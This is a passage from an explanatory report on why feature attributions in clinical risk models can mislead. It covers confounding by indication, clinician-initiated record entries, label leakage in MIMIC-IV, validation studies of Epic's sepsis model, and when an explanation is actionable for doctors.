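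### Drugs that look harmful and a disease that looks protective

The PREDICT equations, developed from the primary care records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimate a person's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes a drug to lower it. The equations estimate her risk at 11 per cent. Changing only the drug entry, from yes to no, lowers the estimate to 8 per cent, so deletion gives the drug a credit of +3 percentage points.

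This is correct for the equations, but it would be a poor reason to stop the drug. Doctors prescribe it to people with a history of high blood pressure. That history itself raises risk, and the equations leave it out. A reading of 120 probably also means something different in someone on treatment than in someone who never needed it. Building the equations only from people who don't take the drug would not help, since these are the people doctors saw no reason to treat.

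Combined controller inhalers predicted worse asthma in Du and colleagues' model, but doctors typically prescribe them to patients whose asthma is more severe or hasn't been controlled by a steroid alone. The study included only patients on some form of controller treatment, so its data can't show what happens without it. Du and colleagues tell readers to treat the attributions as predictive associations, not causal effects.

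In the best-known example, by contrast, a dangerous condition looked protective. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One program produced readable rules, including the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Sending asthmatic patients home because of their low scores would have deprived them of the care that made those scores low.

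The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team decided not to use them on patients. The networks had surely learned the asthma pattern too, and although the team knew ways to correct it, they decided against the networks because nobody could see what similar patterns the networks had learned.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. Their model adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few for pairs of inputs. The curves themselves are the attributions, so they describe the model exactly. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The original project had not noticed the last two effects, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more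 aggressive care. Despite its exact attributions and slightly higher accuracy than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843), the model would have been dangerous for deciding whom to send home.

The team can repair this model by removing the asthma curve or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk, but neither repair gives the risk an asthmatic patient would have at home. Removing the curve treats the patient like a similar one without asthma, and redrawing it puts in an expert's guess. Retraining the model without asthma might not remove the pattern either, because the curves for related inputs such as wheezing could take over some of its effect.

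The intensive care explanation rests on what doctors knew about hospital practice. It is more tentative in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-hand account given to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The doctors thought that asthmatic patients had "probably" gone straight into hospital or intensive care, and that they probably also noticed breathing trouble sooner and sought help earlier. A patient sent home would lose the benefit of intensive care but might keep some of the benefit of arriving early. The asthma curve would look the same whichever reason was responsible.

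### Describing, predicting and explaining

Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, give a general account of why this happens. They use a framework from the statistician Galit Shmueli, who distinguished between building a statistical model to describe patterns in data, to predict outcomes for new cases, and to explain what causes what, including what would happen if somebody acted. They argue that attributions belong under description, even though the field that produces them is called explainable AI.

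Training adjusts a model so that its predictions match the recorded outcomes, using any association that improves the match, whether or not it is causal. An attribution shows which associations the model uses, so it describes the data the model was trained on. The same is true of the curves in Caruana and colleagues' model, which is simple enough to read directly.

To illustrate this, they simulated 20,000 patients in whom they knew every cause of kidney disease, and trained XGBoost to predict the disease from four inputs. The model did well on 100,000 new simulated patients, with an AUROC of 0.80 and accurate probabilities. They then computed Shapley values.

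| Input | Its role in the simulation | Its role in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin | No effect on kidney disease, but diabetes leads to both | Raises the predicted risk, with the strongest association of the four |
| High blood pressure | Causes kidney disease | Matters much more than smoking |
| Smoking | Causes kidney disease by raising blood pressure | Matters least |
| Older age | Causes kidney disease | Lowers the predicted risk |

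Insulin's credit is confounded by indication because the model had no entry for diabetes. Smoking gets little credit because it adds almost nothing to the prediction once the model has the patient's blood pressure. In the simulation, smoking acts only through blood pressure, so a credit near zero is about right for its direct effect. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots, a standard display of how a model's output changes with one input, show such direct effects. A patient considering quitting smoking needs the total effect, which includes the effect through blood pressure.

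Age has the wrong sign because the simulated patients were all in hospital. Both old age and kidney disease make admission more likely, so a young person in hospital is more likely than an old one to be there because of kidney disease. The pattern holds among hospital patients and would improve the predictions of a model used only on them, but old age doesn't protect against kidney disease.

The simulation shows that a model can be accurate while its attributions mislead about causes. Carriero and colleagues designed it to demonstrate this, so it can't show how often it happens in practice. Their argument also assumes that the model fits its data well. Caruana and colleagues' curve for age drops above 100, which they explain as slight overfitting to very few patients, so that part of the curve is a poor description even of the data.

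### Finding errors and suggesting hypotheses

Defenders of attributions can reply that finding a mistake doesn't require knowing a causal effect. Researchers noticed the asthma pattern because one model was readable. In the later study, Caruana and colleagues investigated an odd shape in the heart rate curve and found that 91 per cent of patients had a heart rate of zero and nobody had a recorded value between 40 and 120. The dataset had apparently coded normal rates as zero. Checking AUROC alone would probably have missed this. Carriero and colleagues also list auditing, exploratory analysis and generating hypotheses among the good reasons to compute attributions.

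But they also warn that a surprising direction doesn't prove that a model is faulty, as the example of age shows. Whether it matters depends on how the model is used, so a reviewer can't tell from the credits alone. The asthma pattern would be harmless in a model that forecasts deaths among patients who will all get the usual care, but harmful in one used to decide who gets that care.

A review of this kind also catches only the errors that conflict with what the reviewer already believes. A reviewer will question an attribution that makes blood-pressure drugs look harmful. But if doctors gave a useless drug mainly to patients with mild illness, the model would attribute lower risk to the drug, and the reviewer would find this plausible because drugs are supposed to lower risk.

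An attribution can still be a reasonable place to start an investigation. In the cohort, someone who suspected from the credit of +18.9 that tubes were harmful could compare patients of equal severity and would then drop the suspicion. But the list may not rank the most useful hypotheses first, because the entries that predict an outcome need not be the ones that predict who benefits from treatment. Georgiades and Varnava compared the two rankings in data from an experiment with bonuses for unemployed people in Pennsylvania. Having exactly one dependant ranked 13th for predicting how long people stayed unemployed, but second for predicting how much the bonus changed this. The two rankings had none of their top three in common, though the exact ranks are uncertain, since the estimated effect of the bonus on one typical person was −0.07 in their main run and averaged −0.15 over five reruns.

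### When an attribution equals a treatment effect

An attribution sometimes does give the right answer about a treatment, as deletion did in the cohort once the model had severity. Zhao and Hastie explain why. A partial dependence plot sets one input to a chosen value for every patient, leaves the other inputs as they are, and averages the model's outputs:

g(tube) = average over patients of f(tube, severity)

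The computer scientist Judea Pearl derived the same formula, known as back-door adjustment, for estimating the effect of an action from observational data. In the cohort, it gives a death rate of 6.8 per cent if doctors intubated everyone and 13.6 per cent if they intubated no one.

The formula gives a treatment effect only if the other inputs account for every common cause of the treatment and the outcome and include no consequence of the treatment. The model without severity did not meet the first condition. Adding inputs can make the estimate worse, because some of them may be consequences of the treatment. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) also warns against trying to correct for confounding simply by adding features.

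A study of covid-19 deaths in the records of more than 17 million British adults shows how this can go wrong. Its model gave current smokers a lower risk than non-smokers. Van Geloven and colleagues think this is probably because the model also included respiratory diseases. Smoking causes such diseases, so holding them fixed hides part of its harm. The study included a warning against a causal reading, but policymakers at first took the result to mean that smoking was protective, and France almost left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people.

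Many entries in a patient's record are consequences of earlier treatment. Suppose doctors insert a tube on Monday and the patient's oxygen readings improve on Tuesday. Deleting the tube's entry to explain Wednesday's risk score compares this patient with one who reached the same readings without a tube, so the improvement is attributed to the readings rather than the tube. Cutting the record off when doctors decide to insert the tube avoids this problem, but it does not account for unrecorded factors that affect both treatment and outcome.

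The data must meet three further conditions. First, they must include both treated and untreated patients of each kind. If doctors had intubated all 2,000 severe patients, the model's 60 per cent for a severe patient without a tube would be a guess. Second, whether a patient is in the data must not depend on both the treatment and the outcome, as it depended on both age and kidney disease in the simulation. Third, one patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome. If intubating everyone used up the ventilators, the figure of 6.8 per cent would be too low.

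Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, prove a related result about whether an input is a cause. Suppose the data contain every relevant variable, the independences in the data reflect the causal diagram, the model reproduces the probabilities exactly, and no input is a consequence of the outcome. Then changing an input changes the model's output on average if and only if that input directly causes the outcome. If a direct cause is missing from the data, changing an input that stands in for it can also change the output. In the kidney simulation, insulin stands in for diabetes in this way, but changing the insulin input doesn't treat the disease.

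A randomised trial removes most of these difficulties. If tubes had been assigned at random in the cohort, about 6.8 per cent of patients with a tube and 13.6 per cent of those without would have died. Even a model with no information about severity would then give the tube −6.8 points by deletion, which is the tube's average effect. Treatments in routine care aren't assigned at random, and developers normally choose inputs for accuracy, not to meet these conditions.

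Carriero and colleagues add that a model usually meets the conditions for at most one of its inputs. In the cohort, a model that includes severity meets them for the tube. It does not meet them for severity, because severity leads doctors to use a tube, and a credit that holds the tube fixed leaves out that part of severity's effect.

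## Entries that record what clinicians already suspected

In the invented cohort, the tube's code raised the predicted risk because it was the model's only sign that a patient was severely ill. Many other entries predict outcomes in a similar way. When a doctor orders a lactate test, starts an antibiotic or calls the intensive care team, the decision leaves an entry that tends to be associated with a worse outcome, whatever the test result and however well the antibiotic works.

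Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, call such entries clinician-initiated. They include test orders, prescriptions, diagnoses, referrals and procedure orders, unless these are routine for that kind of patient. A test result isn't clinician-initiated, because it measures the patient. An order for the morning blood count that everybody on a ward gets isn't either, because nobody had to think about that particular patient to place it. An order for the same test at midnight probably is clinician-initiated, since somebody chose to place it. Hospital records rarely mark this difference, so a model can only infer it from patterns such as the hour.

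### The order and the result

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared how well laboratory test orders and their results predict survival. They studied the 669,452 inpatients, outpatients and emergency patients treated at two large Boston hospitals in the year from July 2005, and checked whether the records listed them as alive in July 2009. For each of 272 common tests, they picked one result per patient at random. They then fitted simple models that used age, sex and race plus either the result or the timing of the order (the hour, the day of the week and the time since the last test of the same kind).

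For 233 of the 272 tests, simply having had the test was associated with survival, after adjusting for age, sex and race. For 211 of these tests, tested patients were more likely to die, and blood gas tests had some of the strongest associations. For the other 22, including cholesterol tests, tested patients were more likely to survive, presumably because people who get these tests are often well enough to attend a check-up.

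Of all the patients, 5.0 per cent had died by 2009, compared with 7.1 per cent of those who had a white cell count and 5.7 per cent of those whose count was normal. If we attribute to each step the change in risk that comes with it, ordering the test adds 2.1 percentage points and the normal result subtracts 1.4. A display that highlights whole entries would therefore show a normal white cell count raising the risk by 0.7 points. Tested patients were about four years older on average, which explains part of their higher death rate, but after adjustment their odds of death were still 1.45 times those of untested patients.

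The timing made a larger difference. Among patients with a normal count at 4 am, 14.6 per cent died, compared with 7.0 per cent of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 8.6 per cent of those with an abnormally high one. When a normal count came less than a day after the previous count, 21.1 per cent died. When the previous count was at least a year earlier, 2.6 per cent died after a low count and 4.7 per cent after a high one.

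For 174 tests, adding the timing, the result or both to a model with only age, sex and race improved its predictions of survival. The timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 of these tests, but for 127 of the 174 the best model used both. Agniel and colleagues point out that the hour of a blood test has no effect on the patient's health, so no clinician would delay a test to improve a patient's chances.

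These effects are probably smaller in a model like ARES. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review, explains that hospital staff usually take blood in the early morning so that the results are ready for the ward round. A blood count at 4 am may therefore show only that the patient was in hospital, which is informative when most of the other patients are outpatients but not when everyone is an inpatient. Agniel and colleagues found that the clinical setting explained only part of the link between the hour of a test and survival. Their outcome was also years away, although timing predicted readmission within 30 days better than the results did for 56 of 70 tests.

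The same review gives an example of such a pattern being mistaken for a biological effect. Blood glucose in the records of critically ill patients seemed to follow a daily rhythm, which researchers at first attributed to the body clock. Later work showed that at least part of the rhythm arose because staff tested sicker patients more often.

### Predicting from the hospital bill

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well a model could predict outcomes from clinicians' decisions alone. They used itemised hospital charges, which list what staff did for a patient but not what any tests found. One heart attack patient's charges for the first day include two troponin tests, a lactate, two blood cultures, a chest X-ray, aspirin and a bed with a heart monitor.

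Researchers trained neural networks on 42.9 million admissions to American hospitals between 2013 and 2018, using the first day's charges and demographic and provider details. They compared the networks' AUROCs with the best published figures for models trained on full records, from a study by Rajkomar and colleagues at two university hospitals.

| Outcome | First-day charges | Full record |
|---|---|---|
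| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The charges model did this with less information and less time. Charges carry a date but no reliable hour, so the model had only half an hour of data for a patient who arrived at 11.30 pm, while the full-record model had 24 hours. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with similar accuracy may get much of their signal from what clinicians have already decided. They argue that a model should beat the charges-only figures before anyone uses it to guide decisions about individual patients.

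The comparison shows that a model can get most of the accuracy from clinicians' decisions alone, but it doesn't show that a model with the full record relies on them. A very sick patient has both many orders and many abnormal results, so two models can reach similar AUROCs using different entries. The gap for death is also larger than it looks, because the charges model puts 11 per cent of pairs of patients in the wrong order and the full-record model 5 per cent. The extra data therefore removes more than half the errors, though the patients and hospitals were different. To find out what a particular model uses, one has to remove the orders or the results from its input, as Du and colleagues did when they kept the test tokens and dropped the values.

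A risk score can mislead a doctor when a test comes back normal. Suppose she orders a test because she suspects a condition with a poor prognosis, and the result rules it out. The model may still report a high risk because she ordered the test, and she may then look for a problem that isn't there. If the display attributed most of the risk to the order, she would recognise her own suspicion and could discount it. This works only if the display separates the order from the result, which Du and colleagues' method does not do.

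An order can also mean different things for different patients. Models that Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained only on heart attack patients predicted those patients' outcomes better than the general model did, even though the general model had far more data. Once a diagnosis is established, there is a standard course of treatment, and departures from it are informative. The same drug order may therefore deserve high credit in one patient and none in another, and averaging the credit over the whole hospital would hide this difference.

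### Decided, done, charted and coded

A single event in hospital can have four different times. With a breathing tube, these are when a doctor decides to insert it, when somebody inserts it, when somebody charts it, and when a coder turns it into a billing code. The first three may be minutes apart, but the coding often happens after the patient has gone home or died. MIMIC-IV keeps these times in different tables.

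| Time | Where MIMIC-IV keeps it |
|---|---|
| Decided | Order time, in the table of clinicians' orders |
| Done | Start and end times, in the intensive care procedure table |
| Charted | Storage time, in the intensive care procedure table |
| Coded | Not kept. A procedure code has only the date of the procedure, and a diagnosis code has no date |

Clinicians must place orders for most treatments and procedures through the system that fills MIMIC's order table, according to the table's documentation page, *poe*. Another page, *The procedureevents table*, explains that intensive care procedures often link to a specific order and that an intubation is treated as instantaneous, with its start and end one second apart. Observation times can be approximate. According to MIMIC's documentation for an earlier release, the chart time derives from paper charts, on which nurses recorded observations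 in hourly blocks.

Care can be charted long after it is given. In PhysioNet's *MIMIC-IV Clinical Database Demo 2.2*, a small public sample, one patient's ventilation starts at 1.54 am on 31 July and ends at 10.44 am on 2 August. The entry's storage time is the same as its end time, almost 57 hours after the start. A nurse may well have opened the entry on the first night and completed it at the end, but the table doesn't show this. If a model received the complete entry at its start time, including the duration of 3,410 minutes, its input on the first night would contain evidence that the patient would still be alive two days later.

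The breathing tube code in the Boston patient's record comes from a billing table, MIMIC's *procedures_icd*. According to *The d_icd_procedures table*, the hospital assigns these codes at the end of the stay. So the token to which ARES attributed the jump in risk did not yet exist when the patient got the tube. A version of ARES running live on a ward would need the order or the nurse's charting instead, and it might then attribute the jump to a different entry.

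Some codes have only a date, so software that sorts a timeline must assign them an hour. If it assigns midnight at the start of the day, a tube inserted at 6 pm appears 18 hours early, perhaps before the lactate result that prompted it. The model then has a warning that nobody at the bedside had, and risk that would otherwise be attributed to the lactate is attributed to the tube. If the software assigns the end of the day, the tube appears six hours late, and some of its risk is attributed to the infusions and readings that followed it.

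Diagnosis codes are a bigger problem. According to MIMIC's *diagnoses_icd*, trained staff assign them at discharge, after reading the signed notes. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three ordinary models to predict death in hospital from each admission's diagnosis codes alone. They used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, of which 2.0 per cent ended in death. The AUROCs were between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than published models had reached on the same data with many more kinds of entry.

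The most influential codes explain why. In the logistic regression, the code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death by 113 and palliative care by 98. The other two models also relied heavily on the code for a do-not-resuscitate order. An attribution that highlighted these codes would be faithful to the model and plausible to doctors, so checking for faithfulness or plausibility would not reveal that the model had information from the future.

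One odd code, for a superficial injury to the cornea, ranked 17th in the XGBoost model. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that it predicts survival, because clinicians who take the time to document such a minor injury probably have a stable patient.

Not all of this accuracy comes from hindsight. Doctors know about a patient's diabetes or broken leg from the first day, and Ramadan and colleagues did not separate such codes from those for events later in the stay. But using an admission's diagnosis codes to predict its outcome is common. They reviewed 92 studies, chosen from the most cited, that used MIMIC data to predict an outcome of the same admission, and 37 used that admission's codes. The codes can also be wrong. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a practical guide, warns that a code may stand for a condition that doctors suspected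 before settling on another diagnosis.

Leaving out diagnosis codes doesn't remove every leak. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) predicts death in intensive care from the first 48 hours and excludes the codes for this reason. A second audit then found that an earlier version of the model had been receiving the total length of the stay alongside the patient's age and sex. That length isn't known until discharge, and longer stays were associated with death. The paper removed this input and replaced all the earlier results.

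Orders that clinicians write near the end of a stay can reveal the outcome even when their times are exact. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* gives comfort-care orders and the withdrawal of treatment as examples, and uses a 48-hour window as its main safeguard against them. But a comfort-care order written in the fortieth hour would fall inside that window. Although a comfort-care order reveals what the doctor expects, as a lactate order does, stopping treatment can also hasten death.

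### Sepsis scores before and after clinicians act

The best evidence on how much a deployed score depends on clinicians' suspicions comes from sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. Epic Systems, whose records software many American hospitals use, supplies a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis every 15 or 20 minutes. The first version was a logistic regression whose inputs included antibiotics, which doctors usually give because they already suspect an infection.

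Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They took the highest score in each stay up to a cutoff time, then moved the cutoff earlier. The last row of the table uses only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria and before any order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

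| Scores included | AUROC | Septic patients flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than chance. About 5 per cent of stays involved sepsis, so flagging patients at random would have had the same precision. Although the second row excludes scores after the sepsis criteria were met, at least one of the orders, most often for a lactate, came before the criteria in 85 per cent of the septic stays. Leaving out only the scores after a blood culture order lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, while leaving out only those after an order for fluids lowered it to 0.61.

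Some of the fall may come from having less data. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, so the period before the first order was often short. A short period contains few test results for the model to use and few scores to take the highest from.

The same problem appears in lead time, the interval between a warning and the event it warns of. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, looked at 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston, where the model's first version was already sending alerts. Among the 2,253 visits with both an alert and sepsis, the median lead time was 0 minutes, and half the alerts came after onset. They defined onset by a rise in a score of organ damage. Since doctors' orders often come before that damage, as they did in Michigan, the lead over the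 doctors was probably even shorter.

The second version of Epic's sepsis prediction model uses decision trees that each hospital can retrain on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They then repeated the analysis, timing sepsis from the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture if that came earlier.

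| Health system | AUROC before sepsis | AUROC before the first order | Median lead over the first order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours |

The drop is far smaller than Kamran and colleagues found, even in Michigan, where both studies took place. The second version does seem better, since it also outperformed the first on the same encounters. But the studies aren't directly comparable, because Wong and colleagues included emergency patients and defined sepsis differently. The first version ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 in their data, so its 0.62 in the earlier study is partly due to that study's patients and definition of sepsis.

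The lead times also need careful interpretation. Wong and colleagues set the threshold to flag 60 per cent of septic patients, and the lead times exclude the rest. Between 74 and 87 per cent of flagged encounters, depending on the site, were false alarms. The second version was also sending live alerts during the study. If a doctor ordered a lactate because of an alert, the order would count as the clinicians' own recognition, and the model would be counted as ahead of them.

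Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, which requires signs of organ damage and a suspected infection. In the data, a suspected infection means that somebody ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so a patient whose doctors never suspected an infection can't count as septic. A model trained on this outcome is therefore partly predicting what the doctors will order, and it can seem to detect sepsis before they do because it has learned when they tend to suspect an infection.

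Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals in and around Boston, so no alert could influence anyone. The AUROC was 0.94 with the definition that American hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 with Sepsis-3, and 0.85 with one that public health officials use for surveillance. Under Sepsis-3, leaving out the scores after the first order for cultures or antibiotics made no difference, but this was a weak test because their Sepsis-3 onset was the time of the culture or the antibiotics, which left few scores to remove. Leaving out the scores after the first lactate order was a better test, and it lowered the AUROC to 0.75.

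The choice of patients matters as much. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and it is fairly easy to rank those patients below the septic ones. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the Sepsis-3 AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, question the habit of evaluating a model on only the highest score from each stay. This method gave an AUROC of 0.86 for the second version at three other hospitals in the Boston area. When they instead checked, hour by hour, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. The lower figure is closer to a clinician's experience because she reads a score at a particular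 hour, but it also depends on the choice of an eight-hour window.

None of these studies computed an attribution, so they show when a score was accurate but not which entries made it high. Still, they suggest what an explanation of the first version would have looked like. If the score is accurate mainly after doctors have ordered antibiotics and cultures, an explanation of a high score will often highlight those orders or their results, both of which come from a suspicion the doctors already had. The studies can't show how much each contributes to the score, because moving the cut-off removes both at once.

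An attribution can show how much of a single patient's score reflects clinicians' own decisions. Suppose a sepsis score rises from 5 to 40 per cent, and a method attributes 25 points of the rise to orders and drugs and 10 to vital signs and results. The team could show the doctor these two sums separately. They could also rerun the model on the record as it stood before the first order. A score of 30 per cent would mean that the patient's risk score was already high before anyone acted, whereas 6 per cent would mean that the staff suspected illness before the score rose. Neither check shows whether an explanation is still useful after the staff have made their decision.

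The split is only as accurate as the labels on the entries. Blood pressure readings record physiology, but nurses also take more of them when they are worried, so the score from a model that counts readings will partly reflect that worry. Hardt and colleagues' baseline avoids this problem but also hides the nurses' worry.

### The early warning paradox

Clinicians' suspicions can also make an important entry look unimportant. When a warning sign leads to prompt treatment that saves the patient, the training data pair the sign with survival. In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) argue that this affects any model that learns from hospitals where staff already respond to scores such as NEWS.

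Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients on a ward lose blood and their haemoglobin falls, and 20 of them would die within a day without a transfusion. The staff transfuse all 100, and one dies. Of the other 900, nine die. The risk of death is 1 per cent in both groups, so a model that fits these data perfectly attributes no risk to low haemoglobin. If the hospital took this to mean that haemoglobin doesn't matter and stopped transfusing, 19 more patients would die.

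Logan Ellis and colleagues illustrate the paradox with data from King's College Hospital in London. Haemoglobin alone predicted death within 24 hours no better than chance, while age alone did far better. Ellis and colleagues ask whether a clinician called about an anaemic patient should go and see the oldest patient on the ward instead. An attribution for a model trained on these data would presumably rank age above haemoglobin, although doctors can treat low haemoglobin but not age.

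The experiment is deliberately simple and doesn't prove that transfusions weaken the link between anaemia and death in the next 24 hours. Many patients have had mild anaemia for years and are in no immediate danger, which would also weaken the link. A stronger test would compare patients whose bleeding was treated quickly with those whose bleeding was treated late. Logan Ellis and colleagues warn that just adding transfusions to the model would bring back confounding by indication.

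The paradox and the sepsis results push attributions in opposite directions. An order that follows a suspicion tends to be assigned more risk than its own effect on the patient would justify, while a measurement that reliably triggers successful treatment tends to be assigned less than the danger it indicates would justify. Logan Ellis and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a perfect warning system would be associated with fewer deaths, because it would flag only patients whom the staff then saved.

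They propose predicting when a patient enters a dangerous state, whether or not the patient later dies. A model could estimate this state from the whole record, and they point to ETHOS, which can generate an organ damage score for a patient at any moment. This would remove some of the distortion, because a patient who bled and recovered would still count as having been in danger. But ETHOS would estimate the score from the same timeline of tests, drugs and procedures, so a lactate order could raise the estimated danger just as it raises the estimated risk of death.

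## When an explanation comes in time to guide action

A doctor who orders a lactate test because she suspects shock learns nothing from a display that attributes a high risk to the order. She might learn a lot from a display that highlights a high potassium result that came back while she was with another patient. The two attributions can be the same size and equally faithful to the model, but the second may give her new information while she can still act on it.

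An explanation is actionable if it can change an open decision in a way that improves the patient's outcome. It therefore has to pass four tests:

1. The decision is still open.
2. The explanation tells the person deciding something new.
3. It points to something that somebody can change.
4. Changing it would help the patient.

The table applies the tests to six entries that a display might highlight.

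| Highlighted entry | Is a decision open? | Is it new to the doctor? | Can somebody change what it points to? | Would the change help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of 84 | Yes | No | No | – |
| High potassium result | Yes | Yes, unless somebody has told her | Yes, the potassium level | Usually |
| Lactate order | Yes | Not if she placed it | Only by cancelling the test | No |
| Ibuprofen, in a patient whose kidneys are failing | Yes, whether to give the next dose | Often, if a colleague prescribed it | Yes | Yes |
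| Intubation code | Not whether to intubate | Not if she was there | Only by removing the tube | Usually not |
| Diagnosis code assigned at discharge | No, the patient has left | No | No | – |

An entry can guide action even if the entry itself can't be changed. After a high potassium result, doctors can lower the potassium in the patient's blood. If the record lists a penicillin allergy, they can choose a different antibiotic.

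High potassium can stop the heart, and treatment can lower it within an hour. If the result arrived at 3 am and nobody has opened it, highlighting it passes all four tests. If the laboratory has already phoned the ward, as laboratories usually do with dangerous values, the highlight adds nothing new. It can also fail the last test. Blood cells sometimes burst in the sample tube and release potassium, which makes the result high although the level in the patient's blood is normal. Treating that patient could push the level too low.

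Ibuprofen reduces blood flow to the kidneys, so stopping it would help a patient whose kidneys are failing. Doctors know this from pharmacology and studies of patients, and an attribution can't show it. A model might give ibuprofen a negative credit, because doctors seldom prescribe it to the sickest patients. In the invented cohort of 10,000, a life-saving tube got a credit of +18.9 points. A display that flagged every treatment with a positive credit could therefore miss the ibuprofen and flag the tube.

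Whether an explanation passes the first two tests depends on who is looking at it and when. The doctor who placed the lactate order already knows about it, but the colleague who takes over at 8 pm may not. Electronic records generally log who has opened each result, so software could roughly check whether a highlighted entry is new to the reader. Hardt and colleagues' method comes close to this by keeping everything from before the clinician's last visit in its baseline, so only later changes get credit.

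### Actionable scores and actionable explanations

A score can be worth acting on even when its explanation is not. At a NEWS of 7, the nurse calls a doctor urgently, and the doctor examines the patient to find the cause. The alert is useful because it prompts this examination, even if the points came from the patient's long-standing lung disease and gave the doctor no new information.

A hypothetical case can separate the benefit of a risk score from the benefit of explaining it. A patient's estimated risk of death has jumped, and the doctor who comes to the bedside thinks internal bleeding and infection are equally likely causes. She can treat only one first. The risk of death is 10 per cent if she picks the right one and 30 per cent if she picks the wrong one, so it averages 20 per cent whichever she chooses.

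The display then highlights a fall in haemoglobin that she hadn't seen, and she raises her estimate of the chance of bleeding to 80 per cent. If she treats the bleeding first, the risk of death is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 per cent. The explanation has lowered the risk by 6 percentage points, in addition to any benefit from the alert that brought her to the bedside.

Economists call this the value of information. For an explanation e and a choice of actions a, it is

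value = minₐ E[risk | a] − Eₑ( minₐ E[risk | a, e] )

or the lowest risk the doctor can reach without the explanation, minus the lowest risk she can reach with it, averaged over the explanations she might have received. (In the example, a highlighted white cell count that made infection 80 per cent likely would also bring the risk to 14 per cent, so the average is 14.)

The explanation has no value if it fails any one of the tests. If the doctor had already seen the haemoglobin result, she would have reached 14 per cent without the display. If a colleague had already started a transfusion, she would have no decision left to make. A highlight on the patient's age would leave the two causes equally likely, and if neither treatment worked, the choice between them wouldn't matter.

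The value can also be negative when the doctor believes a misleading explanation. Suppose the highlight convinces her that bleeding is 80 per cent likely when the true probability is 20 per cent. She then treats the bleeding first, and the risk is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26 per cent, 6 points higher than with no explanation.

### Two versions of the ARES paper

The preprint of the ARES paper, first posted in February 2025, presented the Boston patient's risk curve without any caution about late jumps in risk. In the version published in *GigaScience* on 30 September 2025, Renc and colleagues added a sentence to the caption saying that rapid rises in risk right after invasive procedures, such as intubation, should be read as "retrospective severity markers rather than actionable alerts", because they come too late to guide effective treatment.

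The article is more cautious than the preprint in other ways too. In the preprint, ARES "empowers" clinicians with a clearer understanding of each prediction, while in the article it "has the potential to empower" them. A new paragraph acknowledges that frontline clinicians have not formally tested the system. Emergency specialists on the team had given informal feedback, and the team was designing pilot studies in which doctors would work through de-identified cases on mock charts. The team planned to observe when doctors make decisions and to ask them about the timing of the alerts, which would be directly relevant to the first two tests.

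Elsewhere in the article, the caption to the first figure still describes the explanations as "personalized and actionable insights", and a closing section suggests that clinicians could use the highlighted tokens to adjust orders, call in specialists or watch a patient more closely. This doesn't contradict the warning, which covers only jumps after invasive procedures. But the Boston patient is the only real patient whose curve appears in the main article, and none of that patient's highlighted tokens clearly passes the four tests. The lactate test raised the composite risk by 15 points, and its result lowered it by the same amount. The other two highlighted tokens are procedures.

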